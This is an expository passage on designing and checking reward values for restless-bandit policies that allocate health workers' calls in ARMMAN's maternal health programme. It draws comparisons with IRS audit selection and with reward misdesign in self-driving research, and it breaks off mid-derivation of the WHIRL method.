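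The discount factor has little effect here. At 0.99, the value Jain and colleagues used, the six indices under the usual reward keep the same order, and the outer thresholds move only to 1.44 and 7.65.

Giving B more calls reduces total listening. Together, A and B average 0.80 weeks of listening per calendar week if nobody calls either of them, 1.11 if A gets every call, and 0.89 if B gets every call. The calls therefore add 0.31 weeks of listening when they all go to A and 0.09 when they all go to B. Sharing the calls lowers the average only slightly from its level when A gets them all. With a weight between 1.91 and 6, B gets 62.5% of the calls and the average is 1.08, because A still gets a call whenever she stops listening.

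A weight of 2 would be hard to defend as a judgement about how much B's listening matters, since she has the same risk status as A. It is meant to offset her weaker response to calls, so the designer has to choose it using estimates of both mothers' transition probabilities. If B's chance of coming back after a call were 26% instead of 25%, the weight at which she starts getting calls would fall from 1.51 to 1.26.

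## Why the calls gather on a few people

In the three-mother example, B got no calls because A outranked her every week. In a programme with thousands of mothers, no single rival matters that much, and every mother has to beat the same cut-off.

### One cut-off for everyone

When health workers can make 71 calls a week, the policy picks the 71 mothers with the highest indices, so the 71st-highest index is that week's cut-off. A mother's index changes when she stops or starts listening, but about 2,000 mothers do this more or less independently, so the changes mostly cancel out. Once the programme has settled down, about the same number of mothers have a high index every week, and the cut-off barely moves.

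A mother in the two-state model has only two indices, one for each state, and neither changes over time. With a steady cut-off, that leaves three possibilities:

- If both her indices are below the cut-off, she never gets a call.
- If both are above it, she gets a call every week.
- If the cut-off is between them, she gets a call only when she is in the state with the higher index.

With a cut-off of 0.3, for example, A and C would get a call whenever they weren't listening, because their indices in that state are 0.491 and 0.352. B's indices are 0.082 and 0.064, so she would never get a call. Herlihy and colleagues call such an allocation bimodal, because people tend to get either a lot of service or none.

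B's index depends only on her present state, so ten weeks without a call don't move her up the list. In some other programmes, waiting does change the index. For example, if a health worker can learn whether a tuberculosis patient is taking his medicine only by phoning him, his index depends on the planner's estimate of the chance that he is taking it. Li and Varakantham show that without calls this estimate settles at the share of time he would spend taking the medicine if nobody ever phoned. If his index stays below the cut-off while the estimate moves to that value, he never gets a call either.

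### The relaxed linear programme

The same pattern follows from a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Narasimha and Gast (2025), in *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, set one up by relaxing the budget so that the planner may make at most $K$ calls a week on average, instead of every week. With $K = 71$, she could make 90 calls one week and 52 the next.

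Let $y_i(s,a)$ be the long-run share of weeks in which mother $i$ is in state $s$ and the planner takes action $a$. The planner chooses these shares to maximise the average weekly reward,

$$\sum_i \sum_{s,a} R_i(s)\, y_i(s,a),$$

subject to

$$\sum_a y_i(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} y_i(s,a)\,P_i(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } s',$$
$$\sum_{s,a} y_i(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_s y_i(s,1) \le K.$$

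The first constraint makes each mother enter a state as often as she leaves it, and the second makes her shares add up to 1. The last is the budget, the only constraint that involves more than one mother. Every policy that keeps to the real weekly budget also satisfies this constraint, so the solution is an upper limit on what real policies can achieve.

Counting the unknowns shows why the solution is so extreme. Each mother has four shares and two independent constraints of her own. (If she starts listening as often as she stops, both states balance, so the first line adds only one constraint per mother.) With $N$ mothers, there are $4N$ unknowns and $2N+1$ constraints. A standard theorem guarantees a best solution with at most $2N+1$ unknowns above zero. If every mother spends some time in both states, at least $2N$ unknowns must be above zero, which leaves room for at most one more. So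 at most one mother can have a state in which the planner sometimes calls her and sometimes doesn't. For every other mother, the planner either always calls or never calls in a given state.

*Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) uses the same kind of count for classes of identical arms with any number of states. For 2,127 mothers with two states each, the solution consists of 4,254 yes-or-no decisions, one for each mother in each state, and at most one of them is made at random.

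The cut-off can also be understood as the price of a call. Suppose the planner had to pay for each call instead of keeping to a budget, and the price was set so that she would choose to make $K$ calls a week on average. She could then consider each mother separately and call any mother whose index was above the price, because the Whittle index is the price at which calling and not calling are equally good.

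With one call a week on average and no discounting, the best plan for the three mothers is to call A and C whenever they aren't listening, and to call A in about 65% of the weeks when she is listening. A gets 76.5% of the calls, C gets 23.5%, and B gets none. Under the real limit of one call every week, A got 82.6%, C got 17.4%, and B again got none.

Top-K selection doesn't always follow the relaxed solution this closely. Whittle conjectured that his policy would approach the best possible one as the number of arms grew. According to Narasimha and Gast, later researchers proved this for identical arms, provided the population settles into a steady pattern, and found counterexamples where it doesn't. There are fewer results for arms that all differ, as mothers do, and Narasimha and Gast's guarantee is for a policy that solves a new linear programme in every period. The steady cut-off is therefore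 an approximation for ARMMAN's programme, and ten weeks may be too short for the cut-off to settle.

### Concentration under the usual reward

This account doesn't depend on unusual reward values, so the calls should also gather on a few people when everyone has the usual rewards of 0 and 1. This has happened in several simulations.

*Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation* (Prins, Mate and colleagues, 2020) simulated a tuberculosis programme in which a health worker phones 25 of 500 patients a day for 180 days. The reward was 1 for each day a patient took the medicine and 0 for each day they didn't. On average, 75.65% of the patients never got a call. The other 122 or so shared 4,500 calls, about 37 each.

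In that simulation, a call was worth making only when a patient had probably stopped taking the medicine. Prins and colleagues also tried the opposite case, in which a call was worth making only when the patient was probably taking it. In that case, 474 patients never got a call and 24 got one every day, so about two patients were left to share the one remaining daily call. The solution to the relaxed linear programme has almost exactly this form.

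They then estimated transition probabilities from the records of 7,676 patients in an Indian tuberculosis pilot. On average, about 457 of the 500 simulated patients never got a call, while 15 got one every day. Many of those who got none hardly needed one, since 74% of the patients in the pilot took their medicine at least 90% of the time. But about 99 of the simulated patients took it on 162 days or fewer. Even if all 43 patients who got calls were in this group, at least 56 others in it never got one.

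Li and Varakantham simulated 100 arms, with service for ten of them in each of 1,000 periods. Almost half never got any, and 30% got it more than 50 times. The remaining fifth can have received at most 1,000 of the 10,000 services, so at least 90% went to 30 arms. A simulation that Li and Varakantham (2022) report in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* ran for only 100 periods, and it also left almost half the arms without service. If the neglected arms had merely been waiting their turn, the run that was ten times longer should have reached many more of them. (The two simulations may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.)

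### What the hand-set reward changed

The calls in the ARMMAN simulation were therefore probably already concentrated on a few mothers, and the hand-set reward changed which ones. Giving low-risk mothers a flat reward reduces their indices to zero and leaves the high-risk mothers' indices unchanged. With 1,530 fewer mothers competing for calls, the cut-off can't rise, so in the relaxed programme the change can't increase the number of high-risk mothers who never get a call.

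If this also holds under the real weekly budget, at least about 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call under the usual reward either. Jain and colleagues simulated the usual reward for the same mothers when they tested the learned rewards, but they don't report this number. A count of 388 or more would support the cut-off explanation, while a count far below that would suggest that something else left these mothers out, such as how the simulation selected mothers or broke ties.

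Until someone publishes the count, the other simulations offer a rough comparison. If all 71 weekly calls went to the 597 high-risk mothers, about 12% of them got a call each week. Li and Varakantham served 10% of their arms per period under the usual reward, and almost half never got service. Prins and colleagues served 5%, and between 76% and 95% got none. The 65% in the ARMMAN simulation is roughly consistent with these figures, but this is weak evidence because the other simulations ran for much longer and used different populations.

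If every call went to a high-risk mother, all 1,530 low-risk mothers lost any chance of one. Adding the 388 gives 1,918 of the 2,127 eligible mothers, or 90%. Some of the calls taken from low-risk mothers may also have gone to high-risk mothers who were already getting calls, as when A took over C's.

### Noisy estimates and bad states

Prins and colleagues assumed that the planner knew every patient's transition probabilities exactly, so calls can gather on a few people even without estimation errors. Errors can concentrate the calls further, but this added concentration doesn't increase listening.

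Suppose ARMMAN's mothers were all identical. A mother who isn't listening has a 30% chance of coming back without a call and a 40% chance after one. The planner knows the 30% exactly but doesn't know that the mothers are identical. She sorts them into 40 clusters and estimates the effect of a call in each cluster from ten past calls to that cluster.

By luck alone, about 5.5% of clusters, or about two, should show seven or more returns out of ten. In those clusters, a call will seem to raise the chance of returning by 40 percentage points or more, when the true figure is 10. In another 38% of clusters, or about 15, three or fewer mothers will return, so calls will seem useless or harmful. The planner would then give most of the calls to a few lucky clusters, week after week, although mothers there would benefit no more than anyone else.

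Real mothers do differ, but Jain and colleagues' estimates for every cluster and both states came from just 710 calls. Pooling mothers into clusters makes each estimate less noisy, but one unlucky estimate can then put a whole cluster below the cut-off. The mistake may last, because a cluster that gets no calls adds no new evidence about the effect of calls.

This example shows only what noise could do. Jain and colleagues report results for a single set of estimates, so we can't tell how many of the 388 mothers were in that group because of noise. In the 2021 field trial, the policy drew its first week of calls from four of 40 clusters, but that alone doesn't show whether the differences between clusters were real or due to chance.

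Another possible cause, Li and Varakantham argue, is that people who get no service drift into bad states where even a call achieves little, so their priority falls further. They say whole communities could end up like this. They offer this as an explanation for the neglect in their simulations, but they report only counts of service, which don't show which states the neglected arms were in.

In the two-state model, this spiral happens only to some people. When A stops listening, her index rises from 0.123 to 0.491, so a lapse brings her a call. But consider a mother, D, who responds well to calls only while she is still listening:

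| Mother D | Chance of listening next week, no call | Chance of listening next week, call | Index ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not listening | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.103 |
| Listening | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.434 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, D gets a call every week until she stops listening. She then has a 5% chance each week of starting to listen again without a call, so she waits 20 weeks on average before she is eligible again. If she isn't listening when a ten-week programme starts, she has a 63% chance of getting no calls.

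The two tuberculosis cohorts that Prins and colleagues simulated fit this explanation. Neglect was worse (95% against 76%) in the cohort where calls were worth making only to patients who were probably taking their medicine. This comparison is the closest these studies come to measuring the spiral, but it is confounded because the cohorts also had different transition probabilities.

### Is the concentration justified?

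The utilitarian defence is that a programme with very few calls should use them where they add the most listening, because a call helps some people more than others. In the three-mother example, the calls added more than three times as much listening when they all went to A as when they all went to B. On this view, if the programme phones B for the sake of fairness, other mothers lose more than B gains.

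Prins and colleagues found that calling patients in turn achieved only about 56% of the improvement that the unrestricted index policy made over no calls. The 2021 field trial by Mate and colleagues gave similar evidence, although its direct comparison with calling in order of enrolment was not statistically significant.

Herlihy and colleagues object that most patients may never receive the intervention, and that their expected health is worse as a result. A higher average does not help these patients. A fair lottery would give B a chance of a call in every draw, but here she has no chance in any week unless she asks for a call herself.

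The utilitarian argument is also weak near the cut-off. In the relaxed version of the example, with no discounting, a call to A when she is listening is worth 0.143 weeks of listening, and a call to B when she isn't listening is worth 0.100. Moving one call from A to B would reduce listening by about 0.04 weeks, yet A gets three quarters of the calls and B gets none. The argument is much stronger when a call would hardly help the person passed over. We can't tell from a count like 388 how many of the neglected mothers were just below the cut-off and how many were far below it.

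Spreading some of the calls more widely may not reduce the overall benefit much. Prins and colleagues kept 89% of the improvement even when they required a call to every patient at least once every 60 days. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) reports allocations that can be several times more equitable than standard ones, without drastic losses, in three simulated settings.

Concentrating calls on a few people could also fail to maximise total benefit if the model leaves out relevant effects. Prins and colleagues warn that patients may find daily calls overbearing, making later calls less effective. In their paper on soft fairness, Li and Varakantham argue that people who never hear from a health worker may not properly understand the programme, making it less effective in the long run. A model with fixed transition probabilities for each person includes neither effect.

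Some mothers may respond less to calls because of the same disadvantages that count towards their risk scores. A woman who has to use her husband's phone, for example, may miss the health worker's call as well as the automated messages. Her estimated response would then be low, and the policy would rank her lower for it. Jain and colleagues don't break down the estimated effects of calls by risk score, so their results can't show whether this happened.

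## Setting and checking reward values by hand

A designer can catch many of these problems on a computer, before a health worker phones anyone. Jain and colleagues' intuitive assignment, for example, looked reasonable until they simulated it. The designer first decides what the reward counts and sets the reward gaps, then simulates the policy, varies the weights, and tests the result on people and estimates not used in tuning.

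### Deciding what the reward counts

The clearest evidence on this step comes from tax audits, because researchers have compared the results of several objectives on the same tax returns. Like ARMMAN, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to pick a few people from a very long list, and it audited about 0.6% of individual returns a year between 2010 and 2014. But here the people at the top of the ranking are worse off, because an audit takes time and money and can delay a refund that a low-income family needs for rent.

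In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Random audits represent taxpayers as a whole, whereas ordinary audits mostly cover people the IRS already suspects. The researchers trained one model to predict the chance that a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another to predict the amount. They then simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, about 1.1 million people a year.

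| What the ranking counts | Extra tax found | Audits finding $200 or less | Cost to the IRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an error over $200 | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected dollars | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

(Both rows use a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.)

When the reward counted errors, almost all the audits went to people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and none went to the top fifth of earners. Audit rates rose almost steadily with income when the reward counted dollars instead.

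Suppose one tax return has a 95% chance of a $300 error and another has a 50% chance of a $20,000 error. Ranking returns by the chance of an error puts the first on top, even though the second has the larger expected error ($10,000 against $285). Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict with confidence, so counting errors moves audits towards people whose mistakes are easy to spot.

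Counting dollars also has a drawback, because at these rates about 262,000 people a year would go through an audit that found little or nothing, compared with about 39,000 when counting errors.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, treated the selection of tax returns for audit as a bandit problem with dollars as the reward. Each simulated year from 2006 to 2014, a policy chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year later. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted reward found $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random choice, and lowered the share of fruitless audits from 53.1% to 36.5%. Policies that found more money tended to audit people with higher incomes.

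The exception was policies that added a bonus for tax returns whose value was uncertain, which is a standard way to make a bandit explore. These policies audited people with even higher incomes, because the model's errors were larger for them, but found no more money. In effect, the bonus was an unintended extra reward for auditing people who were hard to predict.

The effect on race depended on a different choice. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the difference arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers. The researchers simulated several ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the overall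 rate at 1.45%:

| How the IRS chooses claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual audits of 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

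All the simulated objectives are measured in dollars, but they cover different kinds of misreporting. Many credits depend on having children, and mistakes about who counts as a dependent child are more common on Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that one reason is a rule against claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest underreporting of any kind comes mostly from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black. The researchers also compared models that predicted the amount of overclaimed credit with models that predicted whether there was an overclaim. They found no evidence that this choice explained the racial gap, although it mattered a lot for income in Black and colleagues' study.

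The IRS keeps its selection models confidential, so this is a reconstruction. The ranking by predicted overclaims comes close to the actual audit rates, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the objective matters in practice.

The designer must also decide whether to count the benefit per audit or per dollar spent. Black and colleagues found that audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they set a fixed IRS budget of $125 million and ranked people by return per dollar of cost, almost all the audits fell on people with lower incomes.

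This is defensible because that ranking found $21.1 billion when combined with the dollar predictions. But the cheap audits cost little partly because the IRS chooses to conduct them by post and treats a missing reply as an admission. Elzayn and colleagues found that the pattern by race among claimants of the earned income tax credit largely remained after adjusting for cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, but found enough extra tax to justify the expense.

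The usual error at this step is to count whatever is easiest to record. ARMMAN's 30-second threshold may be an example, since it doesn't measure how much more a mother heard. Counting health workers' time could also change who gets calls. If ARMMAN budgeted their hours instead of calls, and ranked mothers by benefit per hour, women who share a phone and take several attempts to reach would move down the list.

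Another error is to reward the action that should lead to the outcome. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and judged that 13 did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. One of those teams reported that its car drove worse lines because it always tried to stay in the centre. A call programme would make the same error if it rewarded each call to a high-risk mother. The planner would then earn the same reward for phoning a mother who never responds as for phoning one who would start listening again.

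### Setting the gaps and combining features

The reward gaps determine how much a week of listening in one group counts relative to a week in another. If the gap is 1 for high-risk mothers and $g$ for low-risk mothers, one week of high-risk listening counts as much as $1/g$ weeks of low-risk listening. Jain and colleagues' assignment had $g = 0$, so no amount of low-risk listening could make up for one lost week of high-risk listening. ARMMAN's staff had made a much weaker claim, that risk made too little difference. A designer could ask them how many weeks of low-risk listening they would give up for one week of high-risk listening. If they say three, $g$ should be about a third.

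Knox and colleagues used a similar conversion on driving rewards. They compared leaving a car parked with a drive that might succeed or end in a crash, and worked out the crash rate at which the two options had equal expected reward. Nine papers gave enough detail for this. In seven of them, the reward was higher for a drive that was certain to crash halfway than for staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at least as well as staying parked. Converting a penalty into kilometres per crash makes it obvious when one that looks severe is far too small.

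A designer with two priorities also has to choose how to combine them. Suppose a programme wants to favour mothers with low incomes and mothers without a phone of their own. Let $x=1$ for a low income and $y=1$ for no phone, with 0 otherwise. The reward gap could be the sum $x+y$ or the product $xy$. This hypothetical example has four mothers, none of whom is listening this week, and two calls:

| Mother | Low income | No phone of her own | Index with a gap of 1 | Index with the sum | Index with the product |
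| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| F | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| G | No | Yes | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| H | No | No | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

With the sum, F and G get the calls. E, who has both disadvantages, gets none, because her gap is only twice theirs and a call helps her less than half as much. With the product, E gets a call, but F and G lose all their priority and tie with H, who has neither disadvantage. Who gets the second call then depends on how the software breaks ties.

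Most designers would want everyone to have some priority, so they might start from a gap of 1 and add a weight $w$ for each disadvantage. The sum is then $1+wx+wy$, and the product is

$$(1+wx)(1+wy) = 1 + wx + wy + w^2xy.$$

The two rules differ only in the last term, which is a bonus for having both disadvantages. With $w=2$, F and G have a gap of 3 under either rule, while E has a gap of 5 under the sum and 9 under the product. Under the sum, E's index is 0.50, below F's 0.75 and G's 0.72, so F and G still get the calls. Under the product, her index rises to 0.90, so she gets a call instead of G. The product makes sense if each disadvantage makes the other worse, and the sum makes sense if their effects add up.

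If a designer adds a mother's income shortfall to the mother's missing years of schooling, the units could determine whether schooling affects the ranking at all, since a shortfall of 5,000 rupees could be entered as 5,000 or as 5 (thousand). If the designer multiplies the two instead, changing the units multiplies every gap by the same number and leaves a hard top-K ranking unchanged.

Knox and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice. In their example, a reward has separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, so it counts damage to the car twice. ARMMAN's risk score has a point for low income and a point for little education, and these may partly measure the same disadvantage.

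An especially easy mistake is to count a mother's response to calls twice. A designer might give a larger reward gap to mothers who seem likely to respond, but the index already accounts for that response. When mothers A and B from the earlier example aren't listening, a call affects A six times as much as B, so A's index is six times B's. If the designer also makes A's reward gap six times as large as B's, A's index becomes 36 times B's.

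### Simulating the policy and reading the results

The simulation should follow the programme's actual rules, including the minimum time between calls, how people are selected and how the software breaks ties. It should record how many calls each person gets in each run. From these counts, the designer can calculate the share of each group that never gets a call, the spread of calls within each group and the total benefit. She needs the same figures for three baselines: the usual reward, calling people in turn and making no calls.

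The number of runs limits what an analyst can conclude about individual mothers. Jain and colleagues' 60 runs were too few to distinguish a small chance of a call from no chance. With 300 runs, a mother with a 1% chance of a call in each run would get at least one call about 95% of the time.

The usual error is to check only one measure. In Black and colleagues' simulations, the random forest that counted errors wasted only 3.5% of its audits. An older and simpler method, similar to one the IRS has long used, wasted 12.8% but found twice as much money ($6.07 billion against $3.05 billion). Someone who checked only for wasted audits would have picked the random forest.

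Averages by group can also mislead when the groups have different needs. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants tended to underreport by larger amounts, which might have explained why the IRS audited them more. So they compared claimants who underreported by similar amounts, and found that the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate at every level. A call programme could likewise compare high-risk and low-risk mothers who have stopped listening and have similar estimated responses to a call.

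The records have to follow individuals to show whether the same people are selected repeatedly. Henderson and colleagues could measure which incomes attracted audits, but not whether the same people were audited repeatedly, because their data came from a new random sample each year. The people running a call programme know whom they phoned, so they can keep records that follow individuals.

Before changing any values, the designer can use another of Knox and colleagues' checks. She takes two outcomes, one of which people clearly prefer, and calculates whether the reward ranks them the same way. For example, ARMMAN's staff might well prefer two high-risk mothers listening for five weeks each to one listening for ten weeks and the other never. Because the objective is a sum, it rates the two outcomes equally (ignoring discounting), whatever pair of values the designer has chosen for high-risk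 mothers. Adjusting the values therefore cannot fix a mismatch like this.

### Varying the weights

The next step is to vary each weight and look for sudden changes in who gets served. These changes are easy to miss when testing only a few values, as the example with A and B showed.

With hard top-K selection, the designer can calculate where the selection changes. Suppose two mothers have indices $W_i$ and $W_j$ when everyone has a gap of 1. Their order switches when the ratio of their gaps, $D_i/D_j$, equals $W_j/W_i$. In a clustered system like Mate and colleagues', where each risk group has at most 80 different indices, there are at most 6,400 ratios to check, and only those near the cut-off affect who is selected.

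Clustering can keep the jumps large even in a programme with thousands of people. If 40 clusters shared Jain and colleagues' 2,127 mothers equally, each would have about 53. A small change in weight could then lift every mother in a cluster above the cut-off at once, and together they could receive up to three quarters of the week's 71 calls.

Raising all the weights together can hide their effect on who gets a call. In the example with E, F, G and H, suppose the designer uses the sum $1+wx+wy$ and tries larger and larger values of $w$. E never gets a call. Her gap approaches twice F's but never reaches the 2.5 times she would need to overtake F, and she can't overtake G either. The designer might wrongly conclude that the weights make no difference to E. If the designer instead gives low income a weight of 3 and phone ownership a weight of 0, the indices become 0.40 for E, 1.00 for F, 0.24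 for G and 0.35 for H, so E gets a call. Under the product, raising both weights together helps E, who overtakes G at $w=1.4$ and F at $w=1.5$.

The budget needs varying as well. With a fixed number of audits, Black and colleagues' ranking by expected dollars found more than three times as much money as the ranking by the chance of an error. With a fixed budget of $125 million and the same two rankings, it found less, $2.2 billion against $3.7 billion, because it put expensive audits at the top and the money ran out sooner. (These figures are for rankings that ignore cost.)

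A weight is safer when it is far from any jump, because the jumps move when the transition estimates change. For A and B, a weight near 4 would be better than 2, which is close to the jump at 1.91.

### Testing on new people and new estimates

The more sets of weights a designer tries, the more likely it is that the best score is partly due to luck. If she tries 50 equally good sets and each simulation has independent random error, the best-scoring set will, on average, seem about 2.2 standard deviations of that error better than it is.

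The usual simulation is also partly circular, because it treats the estimated transition probabilities as true. A cluster that looked responsive by luck will look responsive in the simulation too. The remedy is to estimate the probabilities and tune the weights on one set of mothers, then simulate the resulting policy with probabilities estimated from other mothers. The tax studies did something similar, with Black and colleagues keeping a quarter of the returns for testing and Henderson and colleagues letting each year's decisions use only results that would have arrived by then.

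ARMMAN's records contain so few calls that splitting the data makes both halves noisy. A designer can also resample the records many times, re-estimate the probabilities each time, and count how often each mother ends up with no calls. A mother who gets no calls under any of the estimates ranks low according to the data. If she gets calls under half of them, her exclusion was mostly chance. Nobody has published this calculation for the 388 mothers in Jain and colleagues' simulation.

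It also helps to separate the effect of the reward from that of prediction errors, as Elzayn and colleagues did. If the IRS could rank claimants by their true overclaims of credits, its audit rate for Black claimants would be 1.08 percentage points higher than for others. Ranking by predicted overclaims raises the difference to 1.75 points. The objective is the same in both cases, so the extra 0.67 points come from the predictions. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims for children, and the father's name is missing for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% for others.

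A designer can check how estimation errors affect who gets calls by simulating mothers with known transition probabilities, which a call programme can't observe in real mothers. The designer can generate records as sparse as the real ones, estimate the probabilities from them, and run the policy first with the estimates and then with the true values. If many more high-risk mothers go without calls when the policy uses the estimates, better data would help them more than new reward values.

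Once a policy is running, it affects the data for the next test. Henderson and colleagues found that a policy that always audited the cases with the highest predictions misestimated average underreporting by 16.4% on average. When the policy chose 10% of its audits at random, the error fell to 6.1%.

They also developed a method that chooses returns at random but favours those with high predictions, much like soft top-K selection. It sorts returns into bins by predicted value, draws a bin with a probability that rises with the bin's average prediction, and picks a return at random within it. The researchers know each return's chance of selection, so they can remove the bias by giving more weight to returns that were unlikely to be chosen. The method found $41.5 million, close to the $43.6 million from always taking the highest predictions, and its estimates were off by only 0.4% on average.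 But the estimates varied a lot from one simulation to the next, with a standard deviation of 31% compared with 8.8%.

ARMMAN could do something similar by choosing seven of its 71 weekly calls at random. Ten weeks would give only 70 random calls, too few to learn much about any one cluster. Over several years, though, the random calls would show how the mothers whom the policy passes over respond to a call.

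### How designers work in practice

Studies of how people design rewards mostly concern a single car, spacecraft or robot, so they offer evidence about designers' habits but not about who loses when a policy divides a service among thousands of people. A bad reward may also be easier to notice with a single agent, because a designer can see a car crash but could easily miss one mother among thousands who never gets a call.

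Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind ten of the driving papers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that replied had used trial and error. They chose weights, trained a car, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to one training method and one test environment, with unknown effects elsewhere. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and the rest of the problem, so readers of the other nine couldn't have checked for this overfitting.

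They do accept trial and error when it changes the designer's understanding of what she wants. For example, if a simulation of a call programme shows that 65% of high-risk mothers get no calls, the designer may realise that she cares about how widely the calls are spread, and she should then add that to the objective. If she only adjusts the weights until that share falls, she may get an allocation that looks better with one set of estimates and fails with the next.

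Automating the trial and error doesn't remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how the trained robot performs. Of 30 design choices for such systems, only four clearly helped. Later revisions brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted weights and left the structure of the reward alone.

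High scores didn't guarantee good behaviour either. Nine of 67 trained policies for a humanoid robot scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's own authors rated them and judged all nine unnatural. Another policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain. The authors' ratings are a small, informal check, though other people would probably also object to the force on the arm.

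In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether better feedback helps people set weights. They cite Booth and colleagues (2023) for the finding that tuning even four weights is surprisingly difficult, including in environments small enough to list every state. In their own, harder task, eleven people who use reinforcement learning professionally or academically tuned eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags.

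All the participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed the weights, they saw the total reward for each clip. Six of the eleven also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. With no ties, it is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward ranks the same way as the expert and $Q$ is the number it ranks the opposite way. A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6.

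Spacecraft trained with the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, and the group with the score also found the task less demanding. But both groups were very small. The standard error for the five people without the score was also 20 percentage points, the largest possible with that average, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

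A similar score could work for calls, with staff comparing pairs of simulated allocations instead of video clips. It would measure how often the reward agrees with the staff's choices, but it wouldn't show which weight to change. Even with the score, participants in the study changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was still too laborious, and then used an algorithm to fit the reward to people's preferences.

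## Learning the reward from an expert's instruction

Jain and colleagues had already tried something similar for ARMMAN's calls. Their algorithm, WHIRL, lets a manager say which groups should get more calls, then searches for reward values that produce such an allocation. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would make a given set of decisions good. They presented it in November 2024 as the first use of inverse reinforcement learning to set the rewards of a restless bandit.

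Learning a reward from an expert usually starts with a record of the expert at work, such as a skilled driver's steering. A call programme has no such record, and a manager could not realistically produce one by picking the best 71 of 2,127 mothers to call each week for ten weeks. Jain and colleagues argue that no human can know who most deserves a call at that scale. They instead ask the manager for a goal at the level of groups and construct the expert's decisions from it.

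### From an instruction to reward values

Suppose the manager asks to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 and 1 to mothers with scores of 2 and 3. WHIRL edits the past records to match, reassigning calls from low-risk mothers to eligible high-risk mothers chosen at random. If 51 of one week's 71 calls went to low-risk mothers, the altered record could show all 71 going to high-risk mothers.

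WHIRL treats the altered records as the expert's decisions and searches for rewards under which a soft top-K policy would probably have made the same calls. Each mother has her own pair of reward values, making 4,254 values in all. Starting from initial values, the algorithm computes each mother's Whittle index, converts the indices into call probabilities, and calculates how likely the altered records are under those probabilities. It then uses gradient ascent to adjust the reward values so that the records become more likely, and repeats the process.

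Hard top-K selection would give it no gradient to follow, so WHIRL needs the soft version that Wang and colleagues introduced. They treat selection as a shipping problem with two destinations, "call" and "no call", and room for only $K$ mothers at the first. The cheapest plan sends each mother wholly to one destination. A regularisation term makes it worthwhile to split her between the two, and the share that goes to "call" is her probability of getting one. With the standard entropy term, this comes to

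$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W_i-c)/\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how soft the choice is and $c$ adjusts so that the probabilities add up to $K$. It is the weekly cut-off with a blurred edge. A mother exactly at $c$ has a 50% chance of a call, and one far below it has almost none.

The algorithm must also compute how each index changes with the rewards. Wang and colleagues used their linear equations for the index to find how it changes with the transition probabilities. The rewards also appear in those equations, so the index is linear in the rewards as long as the best actions stay the same. For a mother modelled with two states and a positive reward gap, this gives the earlier formula, $W_i(s) = b_i(s)\,D_i$, where $b_i(s)$ is her index when the reward gap is 1.

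These pieces combine into a simple rule. Let $a_{i,t}$ be 1 if the altered records show a call to mother $i$ in week $t$, and 0 otherwise. A natural measure of fit is the log-likelihood

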